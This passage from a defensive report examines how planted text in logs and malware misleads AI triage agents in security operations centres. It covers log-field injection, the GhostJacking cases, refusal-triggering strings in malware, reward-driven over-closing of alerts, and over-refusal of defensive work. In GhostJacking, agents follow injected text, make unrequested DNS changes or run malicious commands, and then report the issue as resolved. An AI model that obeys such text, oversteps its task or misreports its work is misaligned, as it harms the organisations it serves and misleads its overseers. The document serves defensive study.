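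| Chance of wrongly closing one alert | All five vanish if errors are independent | All five vanish if errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (no defence) | 15% | 68% |
| 33% (fixed outputs) | 0.4% | 33% |
| 15% (marked fields) | 0.008% | 15% |

The assumption that errors are independent matters more as the defence improves. Compared with independent errors, shared errors make a complete miss about five times as likely without a defence and about 2,000 times as likely with marked fields. A SOC that measured a 15% error rate on single alerts and relied on other alerts to catch what it missed could badly underestimate its risk.

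Two findings suggest that errors do tend to coincide. When Canale ran flash-lite twice on the same 169 alerts, with its random variation turned off, all 169 verdicts were identical. Asking that model again would not have rescued any attack it had dismissed. (Gemini 4's verdicts did vary between runs.)

The other comes from Tsegai and colleagues, whose five approaches dismissed 53.5% of attack alerts on average. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed the same alert at most about ten times out of 225, but they did so 26 times. This compares different procedures on the same alert rather than one procedure across several alerts, but it suggests that some alerts mislead the same model however it organises its work.

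When some of an intrusion's alerts are closed, the remaining ones can protect the defender, but not dependably. The alerts may come from different systems, and an attacker can rarely write text into all of them. Canale also tested a fuller pipeline that links alerts across the accounts and machines an attack touches. It sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, so only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained traces of an attack, but at least one other alert remained for every attack. When Canale repeated the test with new simulated data, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

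A surviving alert also helps only if someone connects it to the other alerts. An analyst who receives the fifth alert, about copied files, may find the first four already closed with plausible explanations.

### Rules that keep hiding alerts

A lasting rule might be a stored lesson that a certain kind of login is harmless, an exception in a detection rule, or a filter that closes alerts before the agent sees them.

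Suppose an attacker expects to set off eight alerts of one kind, and the agent has an independent 68% chance of wrongly closing each. All eight would be closed 4.6% of the time. The attacker would do slightly better with a 5% chance of getting a single suppression rule adopted, provided it matched all eight alerts. If the agent's error rate is only 15%, the rule is more likely to succeed with as few as two alerts. The advantage shrinks if the agent's errors tend to coincide, but a rule still works next month and for other attackers, including those who don't know it exists.

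An exception in a detection rule can also stop an alert from being created, which removes the evidence that something went wrong. A wrong verdict, by contrast, leaves a closed alert that a reviewer might find by checking a sample of closures.

SOCs nevertheless have good reason to use exceptions. In Canale's simulation, one set of detection rules raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Tuning, which included suppressing rules that often fired on the harmless activity of particular people and machines, cut this to 62, while the share of attacks detected fell only from 69% to 60%. However, the tuned rules caught 85% of the attack types that had existed during tuning but only 22% of types that Canale added later. The exceptions may not account for the whole difference, but an organisation that tested its tuned rules only against familiar attacks would not have noticed how poorly they detected new ones.

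The tuning in this test used activity known to be harmless. A live SOC can't guarantee this, so if an intruder is already active while exceptions are being learned, their behaviour could be recorded as normal.

Training can have a similar effect without leaving a readable rule. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts and then with reinforcement learning, which scored its answers. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 point for closing a real attack. For sending an alert for review, it gained half a point if the alert was a real attack and nothing if it was a false alarm.

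If *p* is the probability that an alert is a real attack, the average reward for closing it is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, and the average reward for review is 0.5*p*. Closing has the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4. A model that always chose the action with the higher average reward would close an alert it considered 39% likely to be a real attack.

Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types missing from its training data. Across six reinforcement learning runs, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them. Canale considers the incentive a likely but unproven explanation. Training does not always create this risk. In a separate run that included every attack type in training, the same method reduced wrongful closures, and a second round of ordinary training on labelled examples, without rewards, cut the 36% to 13%. But a SOC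 that rewards an agent mainly for shortening the queue could teach it a broad habit of closing alerts, which an administrator could not find in a list and delete.

### Analyses that never finish

An attacker may be able to suppress an alert by stopping the agent from reaching any conclusion, rather than steering it to a wrong one. Seymour calls this denial of analysis. The model might refuse the task, reach its input or output limit, or decide that its tools have broken.

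Whether a refusal hides the attack depends on the software around the model. If that software closes cases that produce no verdict, a refusal helps the attacker as much as a benign label would. If it passes them to a person, the planted text has drawn attention to the attack. Microsoft's agent assigns an alert to itself when it starts work. If a similar agent stalled at that point, the alert could also be missed, because it could sit in the queue looking as though someone were handling it.

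Canale's fuller pipeline is safer because the model can close an alert only with a benign verdict and a stated confidence of at least 90%. Every other outcome goes to an analyst. ESET, a Slovak security company, similarly advises that a missing answer should trigger further checks and that an organisation should know what each tool does when it refuses a task or cannot complete it.

Failures can also be common without an attacker. Canale tested a small model that had not yet been trained on alerts. It exceeded a limit of 320 tokens (word fragments) on 62% of alerts because it listed every piece of evidence. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.3% of its answers were invalid. At the lower limit, software that treated a missing answer as "nothing found" would have suppressed most alerts.

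If every failed case goes to a person, an attacker who can easily cause failures can fill the analysts' queue. The backlog is harmful, but it is visible and the alerts still exist. The SOC could also run failed cases through a fixed set of checks that don't use a language model before sending them to an analyst.

Models sometimes refuse legitimate defensive work because questions about an attack resemble requests for help carrying one out. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to strengthen systems against attack, but no requests to analyse logs. An agent that reads login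 records may therefore rarely refuse, while one that examines suspicious files could refuse often.

Models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that said so, against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the statements from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that people who claim permission are often trying to trick them. This is awkward for SOC agents, whose standing instructions usually say that they do authorised security work.

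A student whose question is refused can rephrase it, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. They did not test agents, so this risk is plausible but unmeasured. The models they tested are also old enough that the rates may have changed substantially.

### Attempts in real malware

Most known malware that carries text aimed at AI tools targets the analysis of a suspicious file, not the triage of a whole alert queue. But a triage agent may rely on such an analysis for its verdict.

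| Case | What the planted text does | Intended result | Effect on AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Skynet" sample, 2025 | Commands the model to report no malware | False benign verdict | Failed against two models |
| Shai-Hulud, 2026 | Uses a string meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Code | Refusal | Not established |
| Hades, 2026 | Asks for help with biological and nuclear weapons | Refusal | Not established |
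| GuardBreaker | Asks for help with a nuclear weapon | Refusal | Not established |
| Padded JavaScript package | Repeats one phrase tens of thousands of times | No room left for the malicious code | Not established |
| macOS.Gaslight, 2026 | Imitates 38 system messages | Aborted, shortened or refused analysis | Not established |

The Skynet sample is the only one of these with a reported test. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes half-finished malware uploaded to VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service, in June 2025. The researchers gave its code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. This fits the later finding that direct commands are a weak form of attack.

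Several later malware writers tried to make the model refuse instead. This exploits the model's safety training and does not depend on the model accepting a false claim. Shai-Hulud is a worm, or self-spreading program, that steals developers' passwords and keys. Dataminr (2026) dates the leak of the worm's alleged source code to May 12, 2026, and lists refusal strings among the methods of TeamPCP, the group behind the worm.

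Sources differ on where the Shai-Hulud string appeared. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* places it in a separate repository on another user's account. OX Security suspects that this user is a member of the group but cannot show it. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) places the string in the leaked code.

Hades is a related family of malicious Python packages. SC Media reported that the security company Socket had found a request about weapons at the start of the packages' password-stealing code, probably meant to make a model refuse before it reached the rest. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes Socket's assessment that this could work on poorly built tools that feed the start of a file straight to a model. The trick would not affect conventional detection, which matches known patterns or watches what a program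 does.

GuardBreaker shows that the method has spread to targeted attacks. ESET found the text in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The group evidently thought an AI scanner might block the script, but ESET does not report that the script encountered one or that the text stopped a scanner from reading it. ESET also describes the padded package in the table, which needs no forbidden topic because it tries to fill the model's input.

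The most elaborate attempt is macOS.Gaslight, a program that gives an intruder control of a Mac and can steal browser data and saved passwords. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a group of North Korea-aligned operations. The program contains 38 false system messages that report expired credentials, a full disk, exhausted memory and repeated failures. Their formatting imitates the markers an AI analysis tool might place around a sample, so the messages appear to come from the tool rather than the malware. Some also warn of injection attacks, perhaps to make a cautious model stop its analysis.

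An agent misled by these messages could report that its session had failed, without judging the malware harmless. A filter that looks for commands or benign verdicts might find nothing wrong. The SOC would still be safe if it sent failed analyses to a person.

SentinelLABS describes what the text was built to do but reports no test of whether it works. In late June 2026, conventional scanners on VirusTotal still failed to detect the sample, but they do not read text as a language model does, so this is not evidence that the messages work. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states without new evidence that the malware causes AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis.

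The lack of confirmed successes is only weak reassurance, though. Researchers can find planted text whenever they capture a sample, but a successful suppression leaves a closed or abandoned alert that nobody has a reason to reopen.

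## How can an investigation be sent to the wrong place?

Misrouting means giving an alert or investigation the wrong owner, asset, priority or explanation. It can help an intruder even if the alert stays open, because a single wrong detail from the agent may lead an analyst to spend hours examining a healthy machine.

The table shows how six fields of a ticket could go wrong in the payroll example, if someone really had guessed the clerk's password.

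| Wrong field | What the ticket says | What happens next | Evidence that an attacker can cause this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected asset | The attack hit a laptop in human resources | An analyst examines a healthy laptop | One demonstration |
| Source | The logins came from a branch office | An analyst questions or blocks the branch office | Demonstrations with three models |
| Severity | Low | The case waits behind less serious ones | One study, in which planted text rarely lowered it |
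| Owner | The help desk | The help desk treats it as a forgotten password | A related test on five small models |
| Linked incident | Part of an earlier false alarm about the clerk's tablet | An analyst closes both together | Proposed only |
| Suggested cause | The tablet kept retrying an old password | Someone fixes the tablet while the intruder stays logged in | Tests of wrongly closed alerts only |

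Misrouting can also suppress an alert. If the ticket names the wrong laptop, an agent that searches that laptop's records for failed logins will find none. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents tend to dismiss attack alerts when a search returns nothing. Nobody has tested the two errors together, but naming the wrong laptop would produce the kind of empty search that tends to precede a dismissal.

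Asking the agent to check its own work may not help. In one of the approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the agent reviewed its own decisions, correcting 16 wrong ones but making 79 right ones wrong. The reviews often reinterpreted evidence the agent already had, and rereading that evidence won't correct a wrong machine name if the agent never returns to the original record.

### Why a misrouted case is hard to notice

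A SOC can look for wrongly closed alerts by rechecking a sample of closures. A misrouted alert is not in that sample, because it is still open. It has a ticket and an analyst working on it, so backlog and response times look normal. An analyst who finds nothing on the wrong laptop is likely to conclude that the alert was false. The analyst then closes the case, and a later reviewer may be less inclined to question a person's verdict than an agent's.

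An agent's explanation may not reveal that its verdict is wrong. *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson's Microsoft poster at DEF CON 34, describes a triage agent built for testing. Wilson altered one piece of evidence in each trial and found that a single field under an attacker's control could change the verdict while the reasoning stayed coherent.

Wilson nevertheless argues that SOCs should monitor silent closures before noisy escalations. That order seems right because misrouting, though harder to notice from the outside, leaves more chances to recover. An analyst sent to the wrong laptop may still open the original record and spot the mistake, whereas analysts may never look at a closed alert.

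### The SpiderLabs test

The best-documented case of planted text misdirecting an investigation is *Scenario 3*, a January 2026 blog post by Neaves for SpiderLabs, the research team at the security company LevelBlue. In it, an attacker wants a payroll workstation to look compromised so that analysts investigate it while the attack continues elsewhere.

Windows records each failed login with the username and domain that the person typed. Online documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for the username, but Neaves typed 120 characters into each field and Windows recorded all 240. This left enough room for instructions for a model to replace the workstation's name and the source address in its summary without mentioning the change.

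Neaves then gave a record of this kind to a language model instructed to help security analysts by summarising logs. The summary included the payroll workstation and the false address, along with advice to investigate that address and check whether the administrator account was meant to be used from that workstation. The recommended investigation was therefore based on the false details.

The summary also left out the planted text. It shortened the username to "Administrator" and listed the domain as unspecified, although the domain field was full of text. An analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect that any text had been planted.

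The test consisted of one record and one reply from a model that Neaves does not name. Neaves does not report repeating the test or running it with defences in place. The model had no other records to check against, and no analyst took part, so the test does not show that anyone would have investigated the wrong machine. The original record also kept the true name and address in their own fields, so a person or a simple program could have compared them with the summary.

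Neaves reported the long username and domain fields to Microsoft, which decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That decision concerned how Windows records logins, so it is not evidence of how easily the model could be misled.

More than one model produced this result. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, published in September 2025, describes the same trick with web server logs and with logs from SSH, a service for logging in to a machine remotely. The models changed the source address in every example shown. Neaves used a different model for each of the three kinds of log. But the two posts include only successes, so we can't calculate a success rate from them.

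The trick's success is a little surprising, because the planted text was a direct command, and direct commands mostly failed in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. It may have worked because Neaves asked the model only to swap a name and an address. The model could comply and still report a failed login, whereas a command to call an attack benign contradicts the evidence the model is given. Pandey and Bhujang scored whether the model hid or played down an attack, not whether it named the right machine, so their results can't settle this. They did record how often the planted text lowered an alert's severity without making it benign, and the rate was below 8% in every labelling test.

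### Cases sent to the wrong people

A summary can also name the wrong person to contact. The Emerging Evaluations Project planted instructions in web logs for staff to report the incident to the attacker's email address. If they did, the attacker would learn what the defenders knew, and the real response team might hear nothing.

The planted text succeeded in 16.1% of all runs, but the rate varied widely. With ten logs, a version that imitated a relevant security event succeeded every time against the model Qwen 2.5 7B and 98% of the time against Mistral 7B. Repeating the planted text across several of the ten logs cut its success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repetition as noise. The ticketing system that would have acted on the summaries was hypothetical.

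Investigations go to the wrong team fairly often even when no attacker interferes. Engineers who run cloud services face a similar routing problem when something breaks. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 90.7% of incidents detected by monitoring software went to the right team at the first attempt, while 14.3% of those detected by a person had to be reassigned. The software does better partly because it puts the name of the affected service in the ticket's title. That makes the name a useful target for an attacker, and the SpiderLabs test changed this kind of detail.

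*Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that sending an incident to the wrong team can make mitigation take up to ten times as long. The incidents were service faults rather than attacks, so the figure may not apply to a SOC, where an intruder can use the extra time.

### Decoy investigations

In a decoy investigation, an attacker triggers convincing alerts in one place while working in another. The method is older than AI agents. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes an attacker who repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database at a nuclear power plant while slowly changing the reactor's temperature. The login alerts keep the operators busy, so they miss the alerts from the temperature sensors.

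Decoys can misdirect an investigation even if the agent judges each alert correctly. If an attacker targets a database as a decoy, the agent is right to escalate those alerts because the attack is real. Its mistake is to rank them above alerts about the real target. Planted text that exaggerates the decoys could make this worse, but the attacker may not need it.

An agent can delay an investigation by ranking decoys ahead of the real case. Suppose two analysts each take 15 minutes per case, so together they handle eight an hour. Thirteen cases are waiting when they start, and the agent has put twelve decoys ahead of the one real case. The analysts need 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 hours to clear the decoys, so the real case waits 90 minutes before anyone opens it. If the agent had put it first, it would not have waited at all. If the cases were in random order, it would wait a little over 40 minutes on average,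 so more than half of the delay comes from the agent's ranking.

The figure of 15 minutes is realistic. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigation, found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. The real case would wait one hour if each alert took 10 minutes, and two hours if each took 20.

An attacker can lengthen the delay by sending more decoys while the analysts work. If six new decoys arrive each hour and the agent ranks them all above the real case, analysts who clear eight an hour shrink the pile by only two an hour and take six hours to reach the real case. If eight arrive each hour, the analysts don't reach it until the decoys stop. In a sample of 596 alerts in *SherAgent*, most attacks were over within four hours.

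Huang and Zhu cite earlier tools that deliberately set off false alarms in Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, by imitating the patterns it looks for. But they studied the effect on people only with a mathematical model and simulations. They found that an attack heavy enough to be destructive could leave the attacker worse off. Their defence makes selected alerts less noticeable so that analysts can finish the others. It cut the risk by up to 20%, but it could also lead analysts to overlook a real alert that had been made less noticeable.

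Canale's simulation shows how ordinary noise crowds out attacks. When the number of people and the amount of traffic grew tenfold, one detection pipeline went from finding 62% of attacks to finding 32%, with a limit of ten false alarms a day. The pipeline had enough computing power, but each attack had to compete with more harmless activity for a place near the top of the list.

A flood of alerts can also lower the priority of a real one without taking up any analyst's time. Canale's scoring system gives less weight to a rule that fires often, which normally helps. But when the simulated organisation installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the rule for unfamiliar programs lost almost all its weight, and the system found 5% of the attacks that used new malicious programs, down from 70%. An attacker might try to weaken a rule this way before the real attack. Canale did not test that, and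 the attacker would risk being noticed during the preparation.

### Alerts merged into the wrong incident

If SOC software puts a real alert into an incident that someone has already judged harmless, the alert may inherit that verdict.

Suppose the clerk's old tablet had set off a similar alert on Friday. The agent noted a harmless explanation, but the incident was still open on Sunday, when the intruder logged in to the same account. The software added the new alert to Friday's incident. On Monday an analyst read the note about the tablet and closed the whole incident, although nobody had assessed Sunday's login. An attacker could set this up by causing the harmless-looking alert first.

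Microsoft does not publish exactly how Defender groups alerts, but it lists the kinds of evidence involved. Defender can merge incidents when their alerts share an attacker's address, a user or a device, or show similar patterns of attack. An attacker chooses some of these, including which address to use and which account to attack.

Defender limits the danger by not merging two incidents if one is already closed or if they are assigned to different people. The first rule blocks the simplest version of the attack, in which a live incident is merged into a closed one, but it does not protect an open incident with a reassuring note attached. Microsoft states the rule for merging incidents but gives no equivalent for adding a single new alert to an existing incident. Analysts can move an alert to another incident by hand once they notice the mistake.

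Merging can mislead an analyst even when the alerts belong together. Defender moves the alerts from one incident into the other but leaves the comments and activity log behind. If an analyst had written on Sunday's incident that the clerk denied logging in, that comment would not appear in the merged incident. It would still exist in Microsoft Sentinel, the company's SIEM, but an analyst would have to look for it there.

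No published test appears to show an attacker causing a wrong merge, so this is a plausible risk inferred from how the software works. Turning grouping off would be a poor response. When Canale removed the links between related accounts and machines, the pipeline found 62% of the attacks that spanned several systems within its budget, down from 81%.

### Evidence from real pipelines

Most of these tests used artificial logs or a model on its own. Seymour's DEF CON 34 study may be more useful because it uses a production SIEM, so it could show whether a field long enough to mislead a model in a demonstration passes through the SIEM intact. Seymour also set out to separate realistic effects from theoretical ones.

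The full results do not appear to be public. AI Village, which hosted the poster session in August 2026, adds posters to its archive only when authors submit them. Seymour's abstract includes no success rates and does not indicate which side of the line decoy investigations fell on.

Research on digital forensics, the examination of seized devices, has a similar gap. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) list misattribution as a possible aim of an attacker, who could plant a fabricated chat log to shift the blame to someone else. In their three demonstrations, which had other aims, text planted on a device changed a reported conclusion, wrote a file to the analyst's computer and caused network traffic that could alert a suspect.

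They also cite evidence that false explanations may be less effective than expected. In a 2026 study by Thornton, planted comments claiming that someone had already audited a piece of code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models that reviewed it. Code contains much of the evidence a reviewer needs, so a model can check such a claim against the code itself. A triage agent often can't do that with a single login record. It would have to look elsewhere to learn whether the machine named in its summary was the one under attack.

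## How does permission to recommend become permission to act?

If an agent puts the wrong laptop in a ticket, an analyst may lose a few hours. If a playbook automatically isolates any laptop listed in a ticket, the same mistake takes a healthy machine off the network before anyone has read the ticket. The agent has the same permissions in both cases, and only the use of its output differs.

An agent's permissions in a SOC fall roughly into six stages. The table shows what else must go wrong at each stage before a bad output does harm.

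| Stage | Example in the payroll case | What must still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read and summarise | Describes the failed logins to an analyst | The analyst relies on the summary without opening the records |
| 2. Recommend | Suggests closing the alert or disabling the account | The analyst accepts the suggestion and carries it out |
| 3. Change alert records | Closes the alert or raises its severity | For a wrong closure, nothing more. For most other harm, a person or playbook must act on the changed record |
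| 4. Act after approval of each action | Disables the account once an analyst agrees | The analyst approves a wrong action |
| 5. Act alone within approved classes | Disables any ordinary employee's account without asking | The wrong action falls within an approved class, and nobody reverses it in time |
| 6. Change the rules, playbooks or permissions that govern later actions | Adds a rule that closes every alert involving an old tablet | A later event meets the new rule before anyone notices the change |

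The risk does not rise steadily from one stage to the next. Microsoft's triage agent can only change alert records, but it closes false positives without approval, so one error can hide an attack. An agent that must ask before it disables an account can take a more drastic step, but it does harm only if the approver also makes a mistake.

Suppose an agent reaches the wrong conclusion on 50 of 1,000 alerts, and an analyst who checks its work misses one error in five. Requiring the analyst to approve each decision, rather than letting the agent act alone, reduces the number of errors that take effect from 50 to 10. That benefit depends on the analyst having something to check besides the agent's own account. In the SpiderLabs test, the summary alone would have given an analyst no reason to object.

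Changes to rules are harder to catch by reviewing actions one at a time. Once the rule about old tablets exists, each later closure follows it correctly, so a reviewer would have to question the rule itself to find the problem.

### How other schemes divide autonomy

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each function at a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

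Microsoft's agent automates all four for a false alarm, but only the first two for a real attack. Giving the whole agent a single level of automation would hide that difference.

The model is less useful for distinguishing actions by their effects. Closing an alert and disabling an account both count as carrying out an action, so a designer has to weigh their consequences separately. None of the four functions covers changes to the automation itself.

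Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, wrote a scheme specifically for SOCs. Above fully manual work, it has four levels:

- Level 1: the AI ranks alerts and suggests steps.
- Level 2: it prepares responses and waits for an analyst to approve critical ones.
- Level 3: it removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates endpoints itself, while analysts supervise.
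- Level 4: it handles whole incidents and updates its own detection models.

These levels correspond fairly well to recommending, acting after approval, acting alone and changing the rules. But no level covers changes to alert records, so an agent that can only close alerts does not clearly fit any of them.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should allow:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

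Here *A* is autonomy, *C* is the task's complexity, *R* is its risk and *T* is the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. If both weights are 0.5 and the task is as complex and risky as possible, the formula reduces to *A* = *T*. Trust of 0.9 would then give autonomy of 0.9, which falls in the range for Level 4, so high enough trust would allow Level 4 autonomy even for the riskiest tasks.

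That is a problem for an agent that reads attackers' text. In this scheme, trust depends on the system's past performance, its uncertainty and how well it explains itself. None of these shows whether an outsider could have written the evidence. Wilson's test agent still gave coherent reasons when one altered field changed its verdict. Mohsin and colleagues warn that too much trust can lead analysts to overlook errors, but the formula has no term for this risk.

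A newer scheme, Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, sets an autonomy level for each kind of action (reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting) in each workflow. The levels run from L0, where a person does all the work, to L4, where the AI acts alone and a person audits it afterwards. One agent might read logs at L4 but need a person to approve everything it deletes.

Zeltser puts editing a ticket, disabling an account and granting a permission in the same class, Write, because the agent can reverse each in the same system. These actions belong to three different stages in the table above. An employee whose account is wrongly disabled will probably complain within the hour, but nobody may notice a wrongly closed alert, and reopening it does not undo what the intruder did in the meantime. A SOC that uses the matrix can still separate these actions because each row names the specific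 action the agent may take.

Schemes that rank agents' authority rarely give changing the rules a level of its own. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model about the loss of civilian control, comes close, though it is from another field. Its highest level includes altering workflows and how other agents receive authority.

Few systems have reached the later stages in published tests. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 language-model systems for running IT services. Fourteen only gave advice or support, six investigated with read-only access, and two could make changes. *Agentic SOC explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Of the teams using AI in their SOC, 57% required a person to review every verdict, and 30% let the AI carry out low-risk actions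 automatically.

These figures are reassuring only about the agents' own actions. An agent with read-only access can still cause a change if something else acts on its output.

### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is everything its output can cause, including actions taken by playbooks, people or other agents that rely on that output. This authority can go far beyond the agent's own permissions.

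Suppose a SOC wrote a playbook in 2022 that disables any account named in an alert marked "high severity" and "confirmed". Only analysts could confirm alerts then, so the label meant that a person had examined the evidence. In 2026, the SOC gives a triage agent permission to edit alerts and nothing else. An attacker could now get an account disabled as follows:

1. The attacker repeatedly tries to log in as the service account that runs the nightly backups. The attempts fail, but they raise an alert that names the account.
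2. Misleading text in the login records leads the agent to conclude that someone has taken over the account.
3. The agent marks the alert as high severity and confirmed, as its permissions allow.
4. The playbook finds both labels and disables the account, using permissions of its own.

The backups stop, although the attacker never logged in and the agent has no permission to disable anything. An administrator who checked its permissions would find only the right to edit alerts. The attacker can also choose the target, because a failed login is enough to put an account's name in an alert. The agent's effective authority therefore extends to every account that an outsider can try to log in to.

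This involves two confused deputies. The attacker borrows the agent's right to label alerts, and the label borrows the playbook's right to disable accounts.

The agent's effective authority still has limits. For example, the agent can't re-enable the account or disable one that appears in no alert. The SOC could also reduce that authority without changing the agent, by making the playbook skip service accounts or require an analyst's name on the confirmation.

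To work out an agent's effective authority, a SOC can list every field the agent can write, everything that reads those fields, and what each reader can change. It then has to do the same for those changes until nothing new turns up. In this example, setting the severity label might also page an engineer and start a second agent that drafts firewall rules. People are the hardest part to assess, because an engineer can stop a bad verdict by checking the original records but may instead act on the label alone and pass the error on.

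Zeltser applies a similar principle to playbooks, classifying each by its effects. To trigger a playbook that sends email and deletes records, an agent needs permission to do both. This rule is easier to overlook when the agent changes a label that triggers the playbook than when it starts the playbook directly.

### How authority grows without a decision

Nobody in this SOC decided to let the agent disable accounts. One engineer wrote a playbook, and four years later an administrator approved a permission to edit alerts. An engineer could just as easily have added the playbook later, to act on the verdicts of an agent already in use. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, and there may be no document that records both. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 39% of organisations said their use of generative AI for security tasks was informal, with no policy.

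Tools can also combine to let outside text influence an agent's actions. Suppose an agent reads three sources that outsiders can write to and has four tools that make changes. There are 3 × 4 = 12 paths from a source to one of those tools. Adding a fourth such source raises this to 16, even though the new connector can only read. An administrator who reviewed that connector by itself would probably approve it.

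Using one identity for several workflows has a similar effect. If an agent may delete records without approval in one workflow but needs approval in another, a shared identity with both sets of permissions lets it delete records without approval in either. Zeltser recommends giving each workflow its own identity and preventing the agent from choosing which one it uses.

Authority can also grow when one agent hands work to another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies wrote together, describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose outputs other agents gradually come to trust. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to that agent can then approve payments and alter contracts while the audit logs look legitimate. Under Zeltser's rule, an agent may not use another agent to do anything it could not do itself.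 Giving each agent its own identity doesn't enforce this rule, because the second agent acts with its own permissions.

If an analyst approves every request out of habit, an agent that must ask first is in practice acting alone, even though its settings haven't changed. The record of approvals may then help to justify more autonomy. In one of Zeltser's examples, three months of accurate isolations justify letting an agent isolate up to five workstations per incident without asking. SOCs have good reason to want this, since waiting for approval gives an intruder more time. But if nobody tried to mislead the agent during those months, its record is weak evidence of how it handles planted text. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. Those measures would have to include testing against attacks.

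Finally, administrators often widen permissions to stop something from failing. For example, if an agent can't finish its investigations because it can't read one cloud system, an administrator might give it a ready-made role that includes the missing permission and several others. Once the investigations work again, nobody has a reason to revisit the role. In the procurement example, the organisation grants broad access to reduce friction and checks it only at deployment. The six agencies also warn that when a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can use an approval that should no longer apply.

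Connecting an agent through an employee's account, as Microsoft's product allows, can widen the agent's permissions in a single step and obscure who did what. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), warns that a regulated firm may face the question of who owns an action an agent took with a person's credentials.

### GhostJacking

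Researchers from Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, demonstrated several of these problems at the DEF CON 34 conference on August 9, 2026. Their technique, which they called GhostJacking, targeted AI agents connected to three widely used services: Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic; Datadog, which collects logs and metrics; and Sentry, which collects reports of software errors.

The Cloudflare attack began with a web request that the firewall correctly blocked. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how the attacker put text in the field that identifies the browser, and Cloudflare recorded that text in the log of blocked requests. The text imitated a security scanner's report of a fault in the organisation's DNS settings.

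The planted text had no effect until someone asked an agent to review the blocked requests. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent was Cursor, a coding agent with one tool for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing its settings. Cursor changed the domain's records as a supposed repair, which allowed the attacker to redirect the organisation's web and email traffic. Cursor then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

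The analyst had asked for a review, but the agent's tools also let it make changes. A defender looking for malware or an unauthorised login would have found neither.

The attack also worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model. The news reports omit the number of trials. If there were only ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even the low end would be serious, because an attacker can send many blocked web requests with little effort.

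Tenet also used one AI session to write an attack against another. Each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, until the attack succeeded. An outsider could rehearse in the same way against a copy of any publicly sold agent.

The Datadog attack used a key that websites need to send in their own logs and often leave publicly visible. The researchers used it to plant a fake urgent alert that recommended running a command. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it read the alert and ran the command, which installed a malicious package and stole cloud credentials.

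In the Sentry attack, one agent read the attacker's text and another acted on it. Seer, Sentry's AI agent for analysing errors, read a fake error report and presented the attacker's proposed fix as its own finding. Cursor, which had queried Sentry about the error, relied on that finding and ran the attacker's code. Telling Cursor to treat raw error reports as untrusted might not have helped, because it received the fix as an analysis from Sentry's agent.

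This case also exposes a gap in the rule that delegation can't expand authority. Cursor asked Seer a question, and the answer led Cursor, which had more power than Seer, to act. Since Seer didn't delegate anything and Cursor made the request, a check on which agents may give each other tasks would not have caught this.

### How many organisations are exposed?

Tenet's counts measure different things:

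| Service | What Tenet found | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | At least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible agent set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies | Whether the attack would succeed against each one |
| Datadog | More than 2,700 exposed keys | Whether an agent that can run commands reads the logs |
| Sentry | Nearly 2,400 exposed identifiers | Whether an agent that can run commands reads the error reports |

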